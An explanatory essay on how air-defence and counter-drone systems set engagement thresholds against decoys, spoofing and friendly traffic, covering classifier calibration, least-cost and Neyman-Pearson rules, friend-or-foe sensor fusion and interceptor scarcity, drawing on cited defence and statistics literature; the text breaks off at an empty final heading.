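# Engagement thresholds for autonomous interceptors facing spoofing and decoys

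## How an interceptor system decides what to fire at

An air-defence interceptor is a weapon, usually a guided missile and lately often a small drone, that destroys an aircraft, missile or drone in flight. Before launch, a person or a computer must decide whether the object on the radar is worth firing at. Software now does much of the early assessment, comparing sensor readings with patterns from earlier examples and giving the object a score. The engagement threshold is the score above which the system fires or recommends firing. A low threshold sends interceptors after debris, decoys and, in the worst case, an airliner, while a high one lets real weapons through.

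Early missile-defence researchers wondered whether an interceptor could hit an incoming missile, but soon found it harder to work out which object to hit, according to Weiner and Rocklin's *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), a study from Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre. Cheap drones now pose the same problem for every power station and airfield within their range. Ukraine's forces destroyed more than 8,000 Russian drones and missiles in October 2026 alone, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day*.

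### The engagement sequence

An interceptor system can engage an object only after its sensors detect it. Radar sends out radio waves and picks up their echoes, while cameras, microphones and radio receivers pick up light, sound or radio signals from the object. Each type of sensor misses some objects. *Countering the Swarm* (2025), a study by Pettyjohn and Campbell for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains that air-defence radars suit fast, high-flying jets and tend to miss small, slow drones, and that clutter produces false detections. Ukraine therefore combines several types of sensor. An airborne radar can detect objects 300 to 400 kilometres away, ground radars reach up to about 100 kilometres, and microphones on mobile-phone towers pick up the engine noise of attack drones.

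Tracking software then joins successive detections into a path, which gives the object's position, speed and heading. The interceptor needs the path to reach its target, and the path is also evidence of what the object is, since a glider, a jet and a falling fuel tank move differently.

Then the system classifies the object. Weiner and Rocklin call this step discrimination and give several reasons why it is harder than detection. Detection separates a signal from noise, and engineers understand noise very well. Discrimination has to separate many types of threat from many types of harmless object, with an imperfect understanding of how physical differences appear in sensor data, while an opponent tries to make the two look alike. For instance, a warhead is usually heavier than a decoy, but radar can't measure weight directly, so the defence has to infer it from the way the object moves.

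In the simplest design, the system decides whether to fire by comparing the score with the threshold. In practice, the decision also depends on the rules of engagement, the number of interceptors left, which weapon suits the target, and whether a person must approve the shot.

An interceptor can miss its target or do too little damage. A defence can allow for this by firing several interceptors at once, or by firing one, checking the result and firing again if necessary. Firing several at once uses more interceptors but takes less time.

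That check is the last step, assessment, and it can go wrong too. Pettyjohn and Campbell describe how militias sent two drones to attack al-Asad Airbase in Iraq on 17 October 2023. US forces shot down one and damaged the other, but the damaged drone still got through and injured several soldiers.

A threat can slip past at any of these steps, so planners like to repeat the whole sequence in a second layer of defence. If each layer lets through 10 per cent of the threats, two together let through 1 per cent, but Weiner and Rocklin note that this holds only if the layers fail independently. A decoy that fools both layers in the same way violates that condition.

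### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A learned classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that engineers train on a large set of examples with known answers. It takes in each new object's track and sensor readings and produces a number, often between 0 and 1. The more the object resembles the threats in the training set, the higher the number. Somebody must choose a threshold before the system can act on that number, and changing the threshold can make the weapon behave very differently even if the classifier stays the same.

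An interceptor system can make two errors. It can miss a real threat by not engaging it, known as leakage in the missile-defence literature, or raise a false alarm by classifying a harmless object as a threat.

An invented example shows the tradeoff between missing threats and firing at decoys or debris. Suppose 1,000 objects arrive, 200 of them threats and 800 decoys or debris. The readings for each group form a bell curve. The two curves have the same width, and their peaks are two standard deviations apart, a distance Weiner and Rocklin call the discrimination factor, k (so k is 2 here). Of the three thresholds compared, one is halfway between the peaks and the other two are half a standard deviation to either side of it.

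| Threshold | Threats engaged | Misses | False alarms | Harmless objects left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 187 | 13 | 247 | 553 |
| Middle | 168 | 32 | 127 | 673 |
| High | 138 | 62 | 53 | 747 |

Going from the high threshold to the low one results in 49 fewer missed threats but 194 more shots at false targets. Each threshold gives a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, which are both 16 per cent in the middle row. Plotting these pairs for all possible thresholds produces the operating curve. Changing the threshold only moves the system along this curve. Reducing both errors at once requires a larger k, which means better sensors or an opponent with worse decoys.

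The tradeoff between missed targets and false alarms is also much worse for decoys than for noise. Weiner and Rocklin note that a radar can keep false alarms from noise to one in a hundred million or fewer, and must, because it examines millions of small cells of sky. They see no hope of a comparably low rate for decoys, though no attacker sends millions of them.

The best row of the table depends on how serious each kind of error is, and decision theory has a formula for taking this into account. It also depends on the base rate, the share of arriving objects that belong to each class. Here the base rate of threats is 20 per cent, and at the middle threshold 168 of 295 shots, or 57 per cent, go to real threats. If only 50 of the 1,000 objects were threats, and the sensor, classifier and threshold stayed the same, the system would engage 42 threats and fire at 151 harmless objects. Its error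 rates would be unchanged, but only about 22 per cent of its shots would go to real threats.

A classifier is calibrated if, of all the objects to which it gives a probability of 0.9, about 90 per cent are threats, and likewise for other probabilities. If only 60 per cent are, a crew that has agreed to fire at 0.9 is really firing at objects with a 0.6 chance of being threats. Calibration is separate from the ability to tell threats from decoys. A program that gave every object in the example a probability of 0.2 would be perfectly calibrated but unable to tell them apart. A classifier can also rank objects in the right order but give them the wrong probabilities.

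A wrong base rate is a common cause of wrong probabilities. In the example, a reading exactly halfway between the two peaks is equally common among threats and decoys, so it doesn't help tell them apart, and the probability that the object is a threat stays at the base rate, 20 per cent. A classifier trained on equal numbers of threats and decoys would put it at 50 per cent.

### Friend or foe, armed or empty

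A single "threat score" often mixes two questions. One is whether the object belongs to the enemy or is a friendly or civilian aircraft. The other is whether an enemy object is armed or is a decoy that the defence could let pass.

Crews use different evidence to decide whether an aircraft is a friend or an enemy than to decide whether it is a real weapon or a decoy. To identify friends, they rely on IFF (identification friend or foe, a system that electronically queries an aircraft, which replies to show that it is friendly), on flight plans, and on whether the aircraft keeps to permitted routes and heights. A correct IFF reply is good evidence of a friend, but no reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, since transponders break and civilian aircraft do not carry the military codes. To tell real weapons from decoys, the sensors have to detect physical differences such as weight, heat, shape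 or manner of flight.

Firing at a decoy and firing at a friendly or civilian aircraft both count as false alarms, but their consequences differ. The first wastes an interceptor and some time, and may leave the defence short later, while the second can kill people. A threshold on one combined score does not distinguish between them. Most commanders would readily fire at an object with a 90 per cent probability of being an armed enemy drone if the remaining 10 per cent were the chance that it is an empty decoy, but not if it were the chance that it is a passenger jet.

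Weiner and Rocklin could leave the first question aside because their model contains only warheads and the objects that accompany them. The hard comparison for them is between wasting a shot and ignoring a warhead. They judge ignoring a warhead to be worse because the warhead does its damage at once, whereas wasted shots matter only when the interceptors run out. Their ranking does not apply in airspace that enemy drones share with airliners and the defender's own jets.

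Whether a target is armed is only a rough guide to whether it is a threat. *Ukraine's air defense intercepted more than 4,600 aerial targets in August* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) lists 1,031 reconnaissance drones among the targets that Ukrainian forces intercepted in August 2026. Reconnaissance drones find targets for other weapons, so a defender may well want to stop them. The defender therefore has to define "threat" before anyone can train a classifier to detect it.

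### What decoys and spoofing do

A decoy is a real object that an attacker sends so that the defence will mistake it for a threat and spend interceptors or attention on it. In spoofing, the attacker feeds a sensor a false signal so that it reports something untrue, such as an aircraft that is not there or a real one in the wrong place. Defenders also spoof, typically to send a satellite-guided drone off course.

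Whatever method an attacker uses, it shifts the score that the classifier gives an object. The attacker can make harmless objects look dangerous, which Weiner and Rocklin call simulation, so that the defence wastes shots on them. The attacker can also make the weapon look like a decoy, which they call antisimulation, so that the defence does not fire at it. In masking, the attacker varies or obscures the appearance of everything in the attack, so that the two bell curves spread out and overlap. In airspace with friendly traffic, false data could also make a friend look hostile and lead the system to engage it by mistake.

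A more precise sensor can distinguish warheads from poor decoys that a crude sensor would confuse with them. But Weiner and Rocklin observe that measurements of good decoys overlap with those of warheads even for a perfect sensor, because objects of different weights can move the same way. Once only this overlap remains, spending more on precision does not help.

An interceptor system can be confused even when nobody is trying to deceive it. A missile sheds spent stages and fragments that travel along with the warhead, and a friendly aircraft can look hostile if its transponder fails and it strays outside the permitted route.

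### Why time pushes towards automation

Pettyjohn and Campbell estimate that the whole sequence, from the first alert to the decision on a second shot, takes minutes. Some crews now have much less time. Since the summer of 2026, Russia has sent growing numbers of jet-powered attack drones against Ukraine, where mobile fire groups, small teams with vehicle-mounted guns, guard against slower propeller drones. The jet-powered drones can cut these groups' reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*. The Ukrainian news agency УНН, in *Реактивные БПЛА рф делают мобильные группы ПВО Украины малоэффективными* (2026), attributes the same figures to The Times.

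Speed alone does not explain a tenfold drop in firing time, to six seconds. The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026) gives speeds of about 185 kilometres an hour for the propeller drones and about 600 for the newest jet model. At those speeds, the propeller drone crosses three kilometres in 58 seconds and the jet in 18. Six seconds is best read as the bad end of the range, where the drone also appears late or flies too high for the guns to reach it for long. Associated Press reporters watched this happen to one crew near Kyiv. A red marker moved across the commander's tablet, and moments later the drone had passed out of range (ABC News, *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors*, 2026).

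Colonel Oleksandr Saienko, a former Ukrainian brigade commander, argues in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine spent three years learning to catch Russian drones* (2026) that command systems must classify targets by themselves, because a delay of several dozen seconds may rule out intercepting a target flying at 500 to 700 kilometres an hour. He says operators get less and less time, "until automation becomes a requirement". Pettyjohn and Campbell likewise want the Pentagon to buy AI that speeds up identification and engagement.

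How much to automate is a policy question as well as an engineering one. A July 2026 handbook from JIATF 401, the US military's counter-drone task force, limits AI to sorting sensor data and flagging anomalies, and leaves the choice of what to engage to people. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Small Drones, Big Problems* (2026), the handbook distinguishes automation, meaning routine work such as following a track or pointing a camera, from autonomy, which depends on the rules of engagement and the risk to civilians. Some larger air-defence systems already offer their crews both a manual mode, in which a person must order each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the computer fires unless a person stops it.

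## Setting the threshold from costs and base rates

We can use decision theory to choose the best row of the table above once someone has decided how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

### The least-cost rule

Take an object to which a calibrated classifier gives a probability p of being hostile. Call the cost of a false alarm C_FA and the cost of a miss C_miss. If the crew fires, the chance of a mistake is 1 − p, so firing costs (1 − p) × C_FA on average. If the crew holds fire, the chance of a mistake is p, so holding costs p × C_miss. Firing is the cheaper choice when

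p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss)

If engaging a friend is nine times as bad as letting a hostile aircraft through, the crew should fire when the probability that the aircraft is hostile is above 0.9. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proves the same result for any calibrated model. It also shows that grading a classifier by accuracy, the share of objects it gets right, amounts to assuming that both kinds of error are equally bad. More than half the papers it surveyed from two large machine-learning conferences in 2024 used accuracy. An engineer who tunes an identification system for accuracy therefore treats a mistaken engagement as no worse than a miss, perhaps without noticing.

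The costs need not be in money. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives wasted time and the severity of an illness as other examples, and shows that with two classes and two possible decisions, the costs affect the decision only through one number, here the ratio of C_FA to C_miss. Each cost is a difference between two outcomes. C_miss, for instance, is how much worse the outcome is if the crew holds fire at a hostile aircraft than if it shoots. When the harmless object is a decoy, C_FA is the cost of a wasted shot, which rises as interceptors run out. In the rest of this section, the harmless object is a friendly aircraft.

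The rule has a second form, which keeps the sensor evidence apart from the base rate. The likelihood ratio of a reading is how many times more probable that reading is if the aircraft is hostile than if it is friendly. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an aircraft is hostile after the reading equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Firing is then the cheaper choice when

likelihood ratio > (friends / hostiles) × (C_FA / C_miss)

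*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) traces this formula to 1954 work by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox on detecting electronic signals.

Suppose that 90 per cent of the aircraft are friends, so there are nine friends to each hostile, and that the cost ratio is again 9. The threshold is then 9 × 9 = 81. If an aircraft's reading has a likelihood ratio of exactly 81, its odds of being hostile rise from 1 to 9 before the reading to 81 to 9, or 9 to 1, after it. That is a probability of 0.9, which is also the threshold in the probability form, because the two forms are the same rule.

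When the traffic changes, the probability threshold stays at 0.9, but somebody has to recalculate p for the new base rate. The likelihood-ratio threshold itself has to change. Swets and colleagues describe a case in which it didn't. Manufacturers chose cut-offs for HIV blood tests when the tests screened donated blood, and kept them when doctors began using the tests to diagnose patients. Infection rates ranged from 30 per 100,000 among low-risk donors to 45,000 per 100,000 at methadone clinics. With costs held constant, the best likelihood-ratio threshold falls from about 3,000 to nearly 1 over that range.

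### Four invented sensors

*Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999) applies the formula to friend-or-foe identification. Ralston, who worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses, took his identity labels from a system then in development for Aegis, the US Navy's ship-borne air defence. His four sources of evidence are an IFF query, a visual observer, a system that recognises aircraft types without their cooperation, and a network on which units share what they know about each track. He made up all the probabilities, and the ratios in the last column are calculated from them.

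| Source | Output | Probability if friend | Probability if hostile | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFF | Reply | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| IFF | No reply | 0.40 | 0.90 | 2.25 |
| Visual observer | Friend | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| Visual observer | Hostile | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5 |
| Visual observer | Cannot tell | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Type recognition | Friend | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Type recognition | Hostile | 0.05 | 0.30 | 6 |
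| Type recognition | Cannot tell | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.09 |
| Track network | Friend | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Track network | Hostile | 0.05 | 0.20 | 4 |
| Track network | Cannot tell | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 |

The four sources can produce 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 54 joint states. If the sources err independently, which real sensors often don't, the likelihood ratio of a joint state is the product of four numbers from the last column, one for each source. A "cannot tell" result can also be evidence. The network usually identifies friendly aircraft, so a "cannot tell" from it triples the odds that an aircraft is hostile.

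A complete rule of engagement must specify whether to fire in each of the 54 states, so there are about 10^16 possible rules. Ralston reduces these to 55 by ranking the states by likelihood ratio and allowing fire on them one at a time from the top, which gives a series of rules from never firing to always firing. No other rule can engage more hostiles than one of these 55 without also engaging more friends. The ranking depends only on the sensors, and how far down it to allow fire depends only on the costs and the base rate, so engineers don't have to redo the ranking when either of those changes.

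With 90 per cent friends and a cost ratio of 9, the threshold is 81, and only two states have ratios above it. In both, the aircraft has not answered IFF, and the observer and the type-recognition system have classified it as hostile. The track network either also classifies it as hostile, which gives a ratio of 2.25 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 270, or is inconclusive, which gives 202.5. A hostile aircraft produces one of these two states with probability 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.95, or about 13 per cent. A friend does so with probability 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.06 per cent. These are the figures Ralston reports, and they are poor, because even the best possible use of the sensors misses about seven hostiles in eight.

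The rule excludes the next state on the list, in which the aircraft hasn't answered IFF, type recognition and the network both classify it as hostile, and the observer cannot tell. The likelihood ratio is 54, and the probability that the aircraft is hostile is 86 per cent. For every 1,000 aircraft, firing in this state too would stop about 2.2 more hostiles and engage 0.36 more friends. If engaging a friend is nine times as bad as missing a hostile, the added friendly engagements are as bad as 3.2 misses, more than the 2.2 prevented.

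Ralston's system gives each aircraft one of five labels: hostile, unknown-assume enemy, unknown evaluated, unknown-assume friend, and friend. In general, only "hostile" leads to an engagement. Applying the same derivation to each pair of neighbouring labels puts the boundaries between them at likelihood ratios of 81, 6.3, 1.8 and 0.9. The system labels about 65 per cent of hostiles "unknown-assume enemy", along with 4 per cent of friends. Most hostiles are therefore correctly treated as suspect, but the evidence is too weak to justify shooting at them.

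The labels also affect what the cost ratio means. In this example, a ratio of 9 means that moving a friend from "assume enemy" to "hostile" does nine times as much harm as moving an enemy the same way does good. An enemy labelled "assume enemy" is still being watched, and the crew may yet engage it, so this is a milder judgement than saying that one friendly aircraft is worth nine successful enemy attacks.

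Ralston then raises the share of friends to 99 per cent, which he thinks could happen after several days of a successful air campaign. The threshold becomes 99 × 9 = 891. The four sources together can give a likelihood ratio of at most 270, so the best rule is never to fire. Even when all four point to an enemy, the chance that the aircraft is hostile is only 73 per cent. By the same arithmetic, firing stops being worthwhile once there are more than 30 friends to each hostile, or about 97 per cent friends.

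The table below compares these two cases with one that has equal numbers of friends and hostiles, using the same sensors and cost ratio.

| Friends in the traffic | Likelihood-ratio threshold | States that lead to firing | Hostiles engaged | Friends engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 11 | 56% | 1.6% |
| 90% | 81 | 2 | 13% | 0.06% |
| 99% | 891 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Never firing is the best rule only when the evidence is this weak. Ralston adds three more invented sources of evidence: whether the aircraft keeps to the permitted routes, where it took off, and whether anyone has seen it do something hostile. None is very reliable, but together they raise the strongest joint ratio from 270 to 9,900. That is well above 891, so firing can be worthwhile again even when 99 per cent of aircraft are friends. If the threshold is set to catch half the hostiles, the share of friends that the system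 wrongly calls hostile falls from about 1 per cent to 0.2 per cent.

All of this depends on the probabilities in the first table, which Ralston considers the hardest thing to obtain. They vary with range, height and viewing angle. He doubts that anyone could measure every combination, so his stopgap is a panel of experts.

### Fixing the error rate instead

A commander may prefer to limit how often the system fires at friends and accept the resulting misses. This is the Neyman-Pearson rule. The lemma behind it shows that, within such a limit, the system has the fewest misses when it ranks readings by likelihood ratio and fires on them from the highest down until the rate of firing at friends reaches the limit. The least-cost rule uses the same ranking and differs only in where it stops.

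Ralston tries a version that limits each kind of error to 1 per cent. The system works down from the most hostile-looking state, declaring aircraft hostile until it has wrongly included 1 per cent of all friends. It works up from the most friendly-looking state, declaring aircraft friendly until it has wrongly included 1 per cent of all hostiles. It makes no declaration for aircraft in the states between.

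With his four sensors, seven states fall within the hostile limit, and the system engages 49 per cent of hostiles and just under 1 per cent of friends. That is nearly four times the share of hostiles and about sixteen times the share of friends that the least-cost rule engages when 90 per cent of the traffic is friendly.

The main argument for the Neyman-Pearson rule is that nobody has to put a price on a life. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (Huang, 2026) makes this argument for medical screening, where the harms of a wrong result include anxiety and pain, which are hard to express as a cost. Swets and colleagues think the rule suits cases in which people can name the highest acceptable rate of false alarms.

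*How to Control the Error Rates of Binary Classifiers* (2020) also points out that controlling an error rate in this way does not depend on how common each class is, which is an advantage when the enemy decides how many aircraft to send. It also protects the individual pilot. The least-cost rule has no explicit cap on false alarms, as *Imbalanced classification* (2020) observes. In the table above, a friendly pilot is about 27 times as likely to be shot at under this rule when half the traffic is hostile as when a tenth of it is, with the same pilot and sensors.

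A fixed limit works poorly when enemies are rare. If 99 per cent of aircraft are friends, the 1 per cent limit still allows the system to engage nearly 1 per cent of those friends. Among 1,000 aircraft, it would engage about ten friends and five enemies. Under the least-cost rule, it would not fire at all.

Ralston describes the limit as a cap on the probability that any declaration is wrong, but his formula caps the share of friends that the system declares hostile. With 90 per cent friends, that share stays below 1 per cent while 15 per cent of the "hostile" declarations are wrong. With 99 per cent friends, the share is still below 1 per cent, but 66 per cent of the "hostile" declarations are wrong. A commander who takes "1 per cent error" to be the chance that the declaration on the screen is wrong will trust it far too much.

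It is also hard to know whether the system obeys the limit. Huang notes that no classifier trained to approach the best possible one can guarantee that it will stay within such a limit when its training data are finite. In his simulations, classifiers that met a 95 per cent accuracy target exactly on their training data fell short of it on average with new data. Statisticians can correct for this so that the classifier meets the target either on average or with high probability, and a weapon clearly needs the second. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system engages fewer than one friend in a thousand, its testers would need about 3,000 friendly tracks without an error, and the tracks would have to resemble those in the next war.

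A commander can apply both rules and follow the stricter. In the example, the least-cost rule is stricter when 90 or 99 per cent of the traffic is friendly, and the 1 per cent limit is stricter when half of it is. The combination keeps the pilot's risk below 1 per cent and prevents the crew from firing mostly at friendly aircraft when enemies are scarce, but it still requires a cost ratio.

### Declining to declare

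Under Ralston's 1 per cent error limit, his sensor figures imply that half of the hostile aircraft and 37 per cent of the friendly ones get no declaration. He concludes that mediocre sensors can meet a strict error limit, but only by giving no answer much of the time.

If the crew has time for another look, a non-declaration only postpones the decision. Otherwise the aircraft flies on, and if it is hostile, the non-declaration is a miss.

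The least-cost rule can take this into account by treating delay as a third option with its own cost. Suppose that a second look would always reveal the aircraft's identity, but that if it is hostile, the delay has a chance d of letting it through. Waiting then costs p × d × C_miss, since a delay does no harm when the aircraft is a friend. It beats holding fire for good whenever d is below 1. It beats firing immediately unless

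p > C_FA / (C_FA + d × C_miss)

With a cost ratio of 9 and a 10 per cent chance that the delay lets the enemy through, the crew should fire at once only above a probability of about 0.99. The threshold falls to about 0.95 if that chance is 50 per cent, and to 0.9 if waiting would certainly let the enemy through. Any real second look would be worse than the one assumed here, which makes waiting less attractive, but the threshold for firing immediately should still start high and fall as the aircraft gets closer. A crew with six seconds to react to a jet-powered drone gains almost nothing from waiting.

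### Whether anyone can put a number on the costs

Ralston accepts the objection that the least-cost rule's main input, the cost ratio, is a guess. Parts of the ratio can be analysed, such as an attacker's payload and the vulnerability of what it is likely to hit. But the ratio also covers the political and military consequences of killing one's own people, and he expects that commanders will always need subjective judgement.

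People in health care struggle with the same question. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, reports that decision makers there are often unable or reluctant to state the tradeoff they are making between misses and false alarms, or unaware of it.

The usual reply is that any threshold implies a ratio, even if nobody states it. Anyone who fires only when the probability of a real threat exceeds p acts as if a mistaken engagement were p / (1 − p) times as bad as failing to engage a real threat. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the medical example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20 per cent. He considers a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

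Once the base rate is known, a limit on the error rate also implies how bad a mistaken engagement is relative to a miss. With 90 per cent friends, a commander who adopts the 1 per cent limit with these sensors acts as if a mistaken engagement were about twice as bad as a miss. If the share of friends rises to 99 per cent and the limit stays the same, the commander acts as if a miss were at least five times as bad as a mistaken engagement. Without the calculation, hardly anyone would notice this reversal, which few would defend.

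Kaivanto and Steel (2019), in *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values*, argue that the values "implicit" in a threshold are those that would justify it if somebody held them, not necessarily the values that led anyone to choose it. Scientists who treat a result as significant at the 0.05 level, for example, are mostly following a convention. By the same reasoning, a rule of engagement with an implied cost ratio of 2 doesn't prove that its drafters place so little value on friendly crews, only that they have a rule they might not want to defend.

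A more serious objection is that some losses should never be traded against others, so the loss of a civilian airliner should not be weighed against a damaged substation. This is a good argument for a strict limit alongside the cost ratio, and for a much higher ratio where airliners fly. Taken literally, though, it would rule out ever firing in Ralston's model, because a friend can produce any of the 54 joint states, and firing in even one of them means accepting some risk to friends.

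An unstated threshold is likely to vary with whoever is on duty. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and asked technicians, who had far more time than an air-defence crew, to find the cracks in them. Among the 121 who used ultrasound, according to Swets and colleagues, false-alarm rates ranged from zero to nearly 100 per cent. The technicians also differed in skill, but such a wide range means that each was applying their own standard of how sure to be before reporting a crack.

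*Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* (Stroscher and Schneider, 2000) describes a draft NATO standard under which staff prepare a table of losses in advance for each situation, depending for example on the alert state and the aircraft's location. Software then multiplies those losses by the probabilities that the aircraft is friendly, hostile or neutral, and recommends to the operator the option with the lowest expected loss. Stroscher and Schneider built a prototype for a German air-control centre and concluded that such a system gives reasonable results only if its designers manage to build operational experience into it.

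The cost ratio does not have to be exact. Flores and colleagues propose judging a classifier over a range of plausible costs when people cannot agree on one. In Ralston's example, with 90 per cent friends, any cost ratio between 6 and 22.5 leads to firing on the same two states, so a staff divided between 8 and 20 would still choose the same rule. At a cost ratio of 9, the rule is also unchanged for any share of friends from about 86 to 96 per cent. These ranges are wide because four crude sensors produce only a few distinct levels of evidence. With a finely graded score, each change in the ratio would move the threshold a little, though a small error would still add very little to the expected cost.

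## Decoys when interceptors are limited

When a crew fires an interceptor at a decoy, it loses the protection that interceptor could have provided later. The size of that loss depends on how many interceptors are left and how many more objects are coming.

### What a kept interceptor is worth

Let p be the probability that an object is a real threat, and leave friendly aircraft aside for now. A shot averts damage only if the object is a threat and the interceptor destroys it, so firing is worthwhile when

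p × kill probability × damage averted > value of keeping the interceptor

Suppose that a threat does 10 units of damage if it gets through, and that an interceptor destroys its target 80 per cent of the time. A shot at a certain threat then averts 8 units on average. If a kept interceptor is worth 1 unit, the crew should fire when p, the probability that the target is a real threat, is above 1/8. If it is worth 4 units, the threshold is 1/2. This is the least-cost rule, where the loss from a false alarm is the value of a kept interceptor.

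To find that value, the crew can work backwards from the end of the attack. In an invented case, objects arrive one at a time, the crew can fire once at each, and a calibrated classifier is equally likely to give an object any probability between 0 and 1. If the crew has one interceptor left when the last object arrives, it should fire however doubtful the object is, because there is nothing to save the interceptor for. If one more object is still to come, keeping the interceptor for it would avert 0.5 × 8 = 4 units on average, so the threshold for the present object is 0.5. If two more are to come, the crew can fire at the first only if its probability is above 0.5 and otherwise wait for the second, which raises the interceptor's value to 5 units and the threshold to 0.625. Repeating this step for larger stocks gives the thresholds below.

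| Interceptors in hand | Threshold if 5 more objects are coming | Threshold if 10 more are coming |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.14 |

The threshold does not depend on the damage or the kill probability if later threats are as dangerous and as easy to hit as the present one, because both numbers multiply the value of firing now and the value of waiting by the same factor. A crew defending a city against nuclear warheads and a crew defending a warehouse against small drones should therefore use the same table. Only the scarcity of interceptors matters, which is one reason cheap interceptor drones change the problem so much.

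The forecast of how many more objects will arrive is the weak input, because the crew has to guess a number that the attacker knows. With five interceptors left, the right threshold is 0.54 if ten more objects are coming and 0.22 if five are.

A related problem in mathematics concerns a fighter aircraft that must make a fixed number of missiles last until it lands. *The Fighter Problem* (Bartroff and Samuel-Cahn, 2011) lists three "seemingly obvious" properties that mathematicians had conjectured about the best policy: the pilot should fire more missiles per encounter as the destination gets closer, and a pilot with more missiles should both fire more now and save more for later. Similarly, the thresholds in the table fall as the stock grows and as the end of the attack approaches.

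### Why friendly aircraft need a separate threshold

Suppose friendly aircraft are present again, and shooting one down does 90 units of harm, nine times the damage from a threat that gets through. One object is equally likely to be an armed drone or a decoy, and another is equally likely to be an armed drone or a friendly aircraft. A shot at either object uses one interceptor and averts 4 units of damage on average, but a shot at the second also does 36 units of harm on average.

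Limited stocks also raise the threshold against decoys much more than the threshold against friendly aircraft, so no single threshold can be right for both. If interceptors were free and unlimited, keeping one would have no value, so the decoy threshold would fall to zero while the friendly-aircraft threshold would stay at 0.9. If a kept interceptor is worth 4 units, the decoy threshold is 0.5 and the friendly-aircraft threshold rises only to 0.95.

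With these costs, the full rule for an object that might be a threat, a decoy or a friend is to fire when

8 × P(threat) − 72 × P(friend) > value of keeping the interceptor

Even a small chance that the object is friendly greatly raises the threat probability required to engage it. If a kept interceptor is worth 1 unit, a 1 per cent chance raises the required probability from 0.125 to about 0.22, and at a 10 per cent chance no threat probability is high enough. A system would do better to first decide whether the object is friend or enemy, using a strict limit that does not change with the number of interceptors left, and then decide whether an enemy object is worth an interceptor.

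### Trading better sensors against more interceptors

In the simplest version of Weiner and Rocklin's model, which contains no friendly aircraft, every interceptor hits, and the defence sets its threshold so that the average number of objects it fires at equals its stock. For M warheads and N decoys, that means

M × (1 − miss rate) + N × false-alarm rate = number of interceptors

One of their examples is an attack with one warhead and ten decoys. If the defence accepts a 10 per cent chance of missing the warhead, the other results depend only on the discrimination factor k. The figures below are calculated from their formula.

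| k | Share of decoys fired at | Interceptors fired on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9.9 |
| 1 | 61% | 7.0 |
| 2 | 24% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 4% | 1.3 |
| 4 | 0.3% | 0.9 |

Raising k from 1 to 2 saves nearly four interceptors per attack, while raising it from 3 to 4 saves less than half of one. The same table also shows how many extra interceptors would make up for a worse sensor. Weiner and Rocklin warn that adding interceptors becomes expensive when discrimination is poor.

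It also uses more interceptors when the defence will accept only a 1 per cent chance of missing the warhead. The average rises to 3.5 with k at 3, and is about 10 with k at 1, where the defence fires at nearly everything.

### When the attacker chooses the mix

A missile can carry only so much weight, so every decoy uses weight that could have gone to warheads. Heavy decoys closely resemble warheads, but a missile can carry only a few in place of one warhead. It can carry dozens of light decoys instead, but these are easier to distinguish from warheads. The most harmful load is usually a mix, because decoys do no damage themselves but force the defence to work out which objects are warheads.

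Weiner and Rocklin assume a fixed order of moves. The defence first deploys its interceptors and a sensor with a given k. The attacker, knowing the number of interceptors and perhaps k, picks the mix of warheads and decoys that will get the most warheads through. The defence then sets the best threshold against that mix. To be safe, the defence has to buy enough interceptors and a good enough sensor for the worst mix the attacker could choose, even if it expects a different one.

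In the main example, the attacker can launch ten warheads and can replace any warhead with ten decoys. The sensor has a k of 3, and the interceptors never miss. The warhead and decoy numbers in the table come from applying the average-stock formula to each possible mix.

| Interceptors | Most damaging attack | Warheads that get through on average |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10 warheads, no decoys | 2.0 |
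| 10 | 8 warheads, 20 decoys | 0.29 |
| 12 | 6 warheads, 40 decoys | 0.14 |

An attacker with ten warheads has no use for decoys against eight interceptors, because the warheads already outnumber the interceptors and any warhead not launched is wasted. Ten interceptors can stop all ten warheads, so the attacker needs decoys to draw some interceptors away, and it needs more decoys against twelve. An attacker may therefore use more decoys because the defence is stronger, and fewer warheads get through despite the extra decoys.

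The pattern no longer holds when the defence is strong enough. Weiner and Rocklin also model two layers of defence whose interceptors fail 5 per cent of the time. With one first-layer interceptor for each warhead the attacker could launch, the attacker does best by replacing 18 per cent of the warheads with decoys. Above about 1.6 interceptors per warhead, the attacker does best with no decoys, because the sensors reject decoys so well that more is gained by sending real warheads, some of which get through when interceptors fail.

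### A crude sensor in front of a precise one

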